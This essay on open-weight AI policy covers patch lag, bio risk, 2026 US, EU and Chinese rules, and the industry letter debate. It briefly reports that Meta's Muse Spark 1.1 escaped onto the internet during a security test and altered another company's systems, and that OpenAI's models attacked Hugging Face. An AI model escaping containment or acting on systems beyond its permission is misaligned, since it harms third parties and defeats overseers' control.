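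AI has made it possible to find and fix problems faster than ever, jyn thinks, but the hard part is getting the fixes installed. Suppose half of the systems still exposed to a flaw receive the fix every three months. If attackers get an equally capable open model after ten months, about 10% of systems are still exposed, compared with about 40% if they get it after four. On these invented numbers, the narrowing of the lag since early 2025 could leave four times as many systems vulnerable. Extending the lag to a year would reduce the share to about 6%, so most of the benefit comes from the first several months.

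People who take this argument seriously draw different policies from it:

- **A deliberate lag.** Brooks's essay mentions AI researchers who want an enforced gap between closed and open releases, which they call "precautionary friction". This would guarantee some preparation time instead of leaving it to competition. It works only if every developer near the frontier takes part.
- **Tiered release.** *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, would tie a model's openness to its risk. Z.ai did something like this for a short time. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners for two weeks before it published the weights.
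- **No ban for now.** Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that closed models have stayed about six months ahead for several years and will probably continue to. If the closed models are under control, he argues, that is long enough for them to warn people about dangerous open ones and help prepare for them. He doubts that open weights can last in the long run, but would rather wait for this to become clear than fight for a ban.

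Two weeks is very little time to repair the world's software, but Z.ai's delay shows that a Chinese company with a strong commercial incentive to publish was willing to wait, at least briefly, for security reasons.

Alexander's position depends on the lag staying the same. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. According to Anthropic, GLM-5.3 repeated it within weeks. Alexander himself had written in August that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

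### What the replies can and cannot answer

Supporters of open models often cite the case of Hugging Face, which used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July 2026, as The Decoder reported. An essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *when guardrails go wrong*, calls this a clear example of how open models make cyber defence easier. The attackers were closed models, which also supports an argument that 235 companies made in an industry letter of 24 July. They argued that relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe, because closed models can also be breached or misused, as Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development*.

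The incident is good evidence that defenders want models they control. It is weaker evidence that those models need to be at the frontier, because Hugging Face managed with the open models available in July, which were months behind. It also doesn't resolve the concern that releases are irreversible. Open models may help defenders more than attackers today, but if a later one turns out to do the opposite, nobody can take it back. However, delaying open models also delays their benefits to defenders, and a sceptic has to take that into account, especially for organisations that can't get into a programme like Glasswing because they are too small or based abroad.

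Brooks replies that many others besides the developer can reduce harm. Of those he lists, security companies matter most here. A security fix works against every attacker, whichever model they use. But fixes take time to write and longer to install, so this defence works better if open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Brooks cannot rely on this defence and also dismiss the preparation time that the lag provides.

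The strongest reply to the irreversibility argument is that foreign companies will publish their models anyway. Uren (2026) had already described this in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He took a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to mean that the agencies no longer thought they could keep powerful hacking abilities in friendly hands. Once a capability is public, withholding a similar American model does not preserve the option of restricting that capability later.

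This argument covers only models at or below the level of the best open one, so it does not apply to Mythos 5, which was about 24 points ahead of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. Publishing Mythos 5's weights would give every attacker an ability that no open model yet offered. A Chinese company might match it in five months, which is a reason to use that time. So for cyberattacks, the sceptics have a good case for holding back the very best models for a while, but a weak one for holding back models that only equal what anyone can download.

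### Why biology needs separate evidence

None of this shows how much open models would help someone make a biological weapon. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with. That measures how often the model answers such questions, not whether its answers would bring anyone closer to a working weapon.

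The record of past attacks is mildly reassuring. Alexander notes that the median non-state bioterrorist incident on Wikipedia's list killed no one, and that most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, do not scale up to mass killing. But those attackers did not have capable AI to advise them, and biosecurity specialists worry most about a pathogen that spreads by itself. Preparation time may also help less against biological attacks than against cyberattacks. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas a new vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time, so a lag of four to seven months would leave much of that work undone.

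## Government rules and the cost of depending on closed models

Brooks gives two reasons for openness that would still matter if nobody could settle how dangerous the models are. He argues that precautionary rules burden open developers more than closed ones, and that relying on a few closed providers harms an economy. Events in 2026 tested both claims in a way he had not predicted, because the US government's harshest action against an AI model that year targeted a closed one.

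### What became of the rules Brooks objected to

Most of the American proposals that worried Brooks failed or became much weaker. In his AI Frontiers essay, he quotes a plan to license frontier models that would have let developers openly release only those "with low risk". Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed such a scheme in April 2024. Developers would have had to notify the government when building a very large model and get a licence before deploying it. A bill followed in December, but it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

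In January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have banned imports of AI technology from China and exports of American AI to China, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Downloading a Chinese model is arguably importing it, which is probably why Brooks says some proposals would criminalise even downloading an open model. The bill did not become law, and Chinese open models were still legal for commercial use in the United States in October 2026, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

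Brooks also lists five states that tried to make developers liable for what other people do with their models. California's 2024 bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophic misuse and to be able to shut a model down. Its sponsors limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled, which addressed one of the open developers' main complaints, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The law he signed a year later mostly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. The bills in Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont were still proposals when Brooks wrote.

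The European Union's AI Act is different because it is in force. It excuses open models from some paperwork, but the exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total was roughly

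6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

or nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek built R1, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or a third of the threshold. So the law's presumption caught Llama and missed the basis of a stronger reasoning model, which supports Brooks's complaint that such thresholds are arbitrary.

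But testing a model and documenting the results is close to what Brooks would accept, and he criticises large companies for resisting the EU's requirements to do so. His objection makes more sense against the duty to reduce risks after release and vague liability for harm that strangers cause.

### Duties that an open developer cannot carry out

A US Commerce Department order to Anthropic shows why control over the model matters. The order, issued on 12 June 2026, required Anthropic to have a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

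If the same order had reached a company that had published its weights the day before, that company couldn't have checked anyone's nationality either, and it would have had nothing to switch off. Other duties cause similar problems. A developer can't monitor misuse on computers it can't access, and if it is liable for modified versions, its liability grows with every stranger who retrains the model. An article in Just Security similarly argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their customers were, which would destroy open access while doing little about misuse at home.

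Brooks is therefore right that many precautionary rules are harder on open developers, but that doesn't necessarily make them unfair. An open developer cannot obey an order to withdraw a dangerous model, and that inability also makes the release more dangerous. This makes Brooks's point about custody a weak argument against a power to stop a dangerous release. It is a good argument against identity checks on everyone who downloads a harmless model, because the model poses no risk that would justify the burden.

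### How Washington treated closed and open models in 2026

Because a closed developer controls access to its models, the government can also take control of that access. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's advanced models on 30 June, after the company agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and work more closely with the government, MeriTalk reported. Access returned the next day. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

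In August, the White House exempted open models from its new framework for testing advanced AI before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. The government gets 30 days to review a model, during which the company must store it securely, limit which employees can use it and log their access. No part of the framework may be read as restricting open models after release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as applying to American companies. Chinese companies were unlikely to volunteer for an American review anyway.

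This is nearly the reverse of what Brooks feared. Even the Biden administration's export rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration soon abandoned, covered some closed weights but not published ones. In summer 2026, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large companies to be able to shut down the models they host. It likewise would not apply to downloaded copies.

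In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) uses Meta to illustrate an odd result of the exemption. During a security test, a testing firm's mistake let Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 get onto the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, saw no sense in exempting that version from review because its weights would be public.

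Open developers still have some reason to worry, because officials told the industry in August that they might extend the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House has kept the text secret and generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its previews. A start-up planning an open release therefore can't read the rules that might apply to it next year.

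### The position on Chinese open models

The Trump administration considered much tougher action against Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the administration had also discussed a trade blacklist and making American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models.

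By mid-October it had done neither, and the proposals still under consideration concerned government purchases. Zhou describes two. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would apply a similar ban to the Defense Department, including models made by retraining, compressing or merging Chinese ones. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued new rules on China's remote access to advanced American chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes them as an attempt to limit the training of Chinese models. The rules don't restrict downloads, but they could still widen the lag.

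Beijing may restrict Chinese open models more than Washington does. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but companies would face controls on deploying restricted technology abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). By contrast, the American order in June treated use of a hosted model as an export. The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported on 24 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them overseas. So Chinese open releases can continue, but they may increasingly need Beijing's approval.

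### Whether a law can allow every open release

Some defenders of open models would object to almost any law that could apply to those models. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded to their complaints about the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. The bill would turn state rules on safety plans and incident reports into federal law, add an emergency power to shut models down, and license only companies with very large revenues and AI spending. Mowshowitz had not yet read the bill closely, so he addressed its critics' demands instead. They wanted a law that would let anyone publish any open model, whatever the government decided about it, and would also deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. He told them to "pick at most one" of those two goals.

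This is slightly too strong. A law could make DNA suppliers screen their orders or software companies fix flaws faster, and either would reduce catastrophic risk while leaving every model release legal. Brooks relies on such defences. But if a model would be released before they are ready, the only protection is to delay it.

Under Brooks's proposal, a developer whose model fails the outside evaluation he would accept can apparently publish it anyway, as long as it explains why. But his general test for restrictions suggests that the government should be able to stop the release if no less burdensome measure would reduce the risk, since a bad result from a careful evaluation is about the best evidence of unacceptable risk it could hope for. The government would also need the power to hold back the weights while it decided. Brooks does not propose that power, but it fits his test, and adding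 it would answer Mowshowitz's objection because Brooks would no longer be allowing every release.

MacCarthy would ban any model that failed safety testing and enforce the ban through hosting sites such as Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. This would probably work better against ordinary businesses than against criminals, who can keep private copies. He compares the ban to gun control, which reduces harm without stopping every criminal, but files are much easier to copy than guns. Holding back a model is more effective than banning it after release, though an American hold would not bind Chinese developers. To address this, MacCarthy would make safety testing a condition of access to the American market and use that as leverage in talks with China.

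### The industry letter and Anthropic's response

The dispute became public in July 2026, when Kimi K3's debut prompted talk of restricting Chinese models. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, technology companies urged the government to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They admitted that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that openness spreads the benefits of AI, gives customers more control and lets more people find and fix weaknesses. They also asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers.

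Many of the signatories would gain from cheap models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers. Mowshowitz says these companies want to "commoditize their complements", which means lowering the price of whatever customers buy alongside their own products. Black Forest Labs, Brooks's employer, also signed, as did Cinder, the firm that tests its models. It is harder to explain why Google and OpenAI signed, since they depend on selling closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out. But the letter did not commit them to publishing anything, so they gave up little by signing.

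Anthropic, the only frontier company that declined to sign, published its response three days later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve little, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation of American models, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

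Amodei disputed the signatories' claim that broad access helps defenders. In biology, he worried that a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while defending against it would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions. Like the signatories, he has a stake in the debate, because the chip controls and the action on distillation would slow Anthropic's competitors.

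The proposed tests would probably be harder for open models to pass, even though they sound neutral. A sensible evaluator would test each model as an attacker would encounter it. A closed model would be tested with its safeguards on, plus whatever tricks get past them, and an open model with its safeguards removed. Two equally capable models could then get different results. Brooks might call this another burden on openness, but it would come from a measured difference in risk, which he says policy should respond to.

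### What the June withdrawal cost customers

The June order is the best example so far of the dependence Brooks warned about. Customers around the world, including Americans, whom the order did not target, lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. They had no say in the decision and no copy of the model to run themselves. A company running an open model on its own machines would have kept working. Soon after Fable 5 came back, some users reported that it performed worse than before. Without the weights, they couldn't run the old version beside the new one to check.

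But the order affected only two models, so most customers could switch to an older Anthropic model or to a competitor. An open model a few months behind would also have been a reasonable backup for all but the hardest work.

Open weights also leave other kinds of dependence in place. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) warns Europeans that adopting Chinese open models uncritically would only replace one dependency with another. The second is milder, because a Chinese company cannot switch off a model stored on a German server. But it can stop publishing new versions. An American company that builds its product on Alibaba's Qwen could also lose the Defense Department as a customer if the Senate's proposal becomes law.

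### How much of the benefit needs frontier models

Developers make wide use of the freedom to adapt open models. Brooks reports that by August 2025 they had shared over 38,000 versions derived from Mistral's models, 140,000 from Meta's Llama and 160,000 from Qwen. These numbers show a great deal of experimentation, but they don't measure how many of the versions were useful. The original models were mostly behind the frontier, so developers adapted them widely despite the lag.

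Scientific research gives better evidence that some work needs a model's weights. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, examined more than 250 publications for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They identified seven kinds of use that require weights, such as retraining a model, compressing it or studying its internal workings. But they chose publications that needed the weights, so their review cannot show how common such research is or how much of it would need the best model.

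The largest figure in the debate is an estimated $24.8 billion that consumers would save in 2025 by switching to open models. It comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue (2025), who used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. Closed models handled about 80% of the usage there, even though they cost about six times as much as open models on average. Nagle and Yue calculated what customers would save by switching wherever an open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks, then extended the result to the whole market.

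The estimate measures what customers could have saved with open models that already existed, so it reveals little about the value of opening the frontier. It also leaves Brooks to explain why so many customers stay with closed models when they have a cheaper choice. Some may not know about the alternatives or may find switching difficult. Others may value reliability or support, which benchmarks don't measure. Either way, much of their dependence has causes that publishing a better model would not remove.

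Privacy is a more direct benefit. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for analysing sensitive data and for regulated work, and a hospital or law office that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send confidential records to anyone else. But larger models are harder to run this way. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, so storing each one in a single byte takes 816 gigabytes, which requires eleven AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A small business would probably rent those chips from a cloud company and then have to trust that company with its data.

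The industry letter itself recommends keeping the largest models for "genuine frontier problems" and using smaller, specialised ones for everything else. This matches what Brooks told Frazier and colleagues about most users' needs. The users who do need frontier models include security teams whose attackers have the best models, and researchers who want to know how those models work. Some researchers could manage without a public release. Mowshowitz relays Neil Chowdhury's suggestion that companies let researchers examine a model's internals without putting the weights online. The weights might still leak, and a company's critics would need its permission to examine its model.
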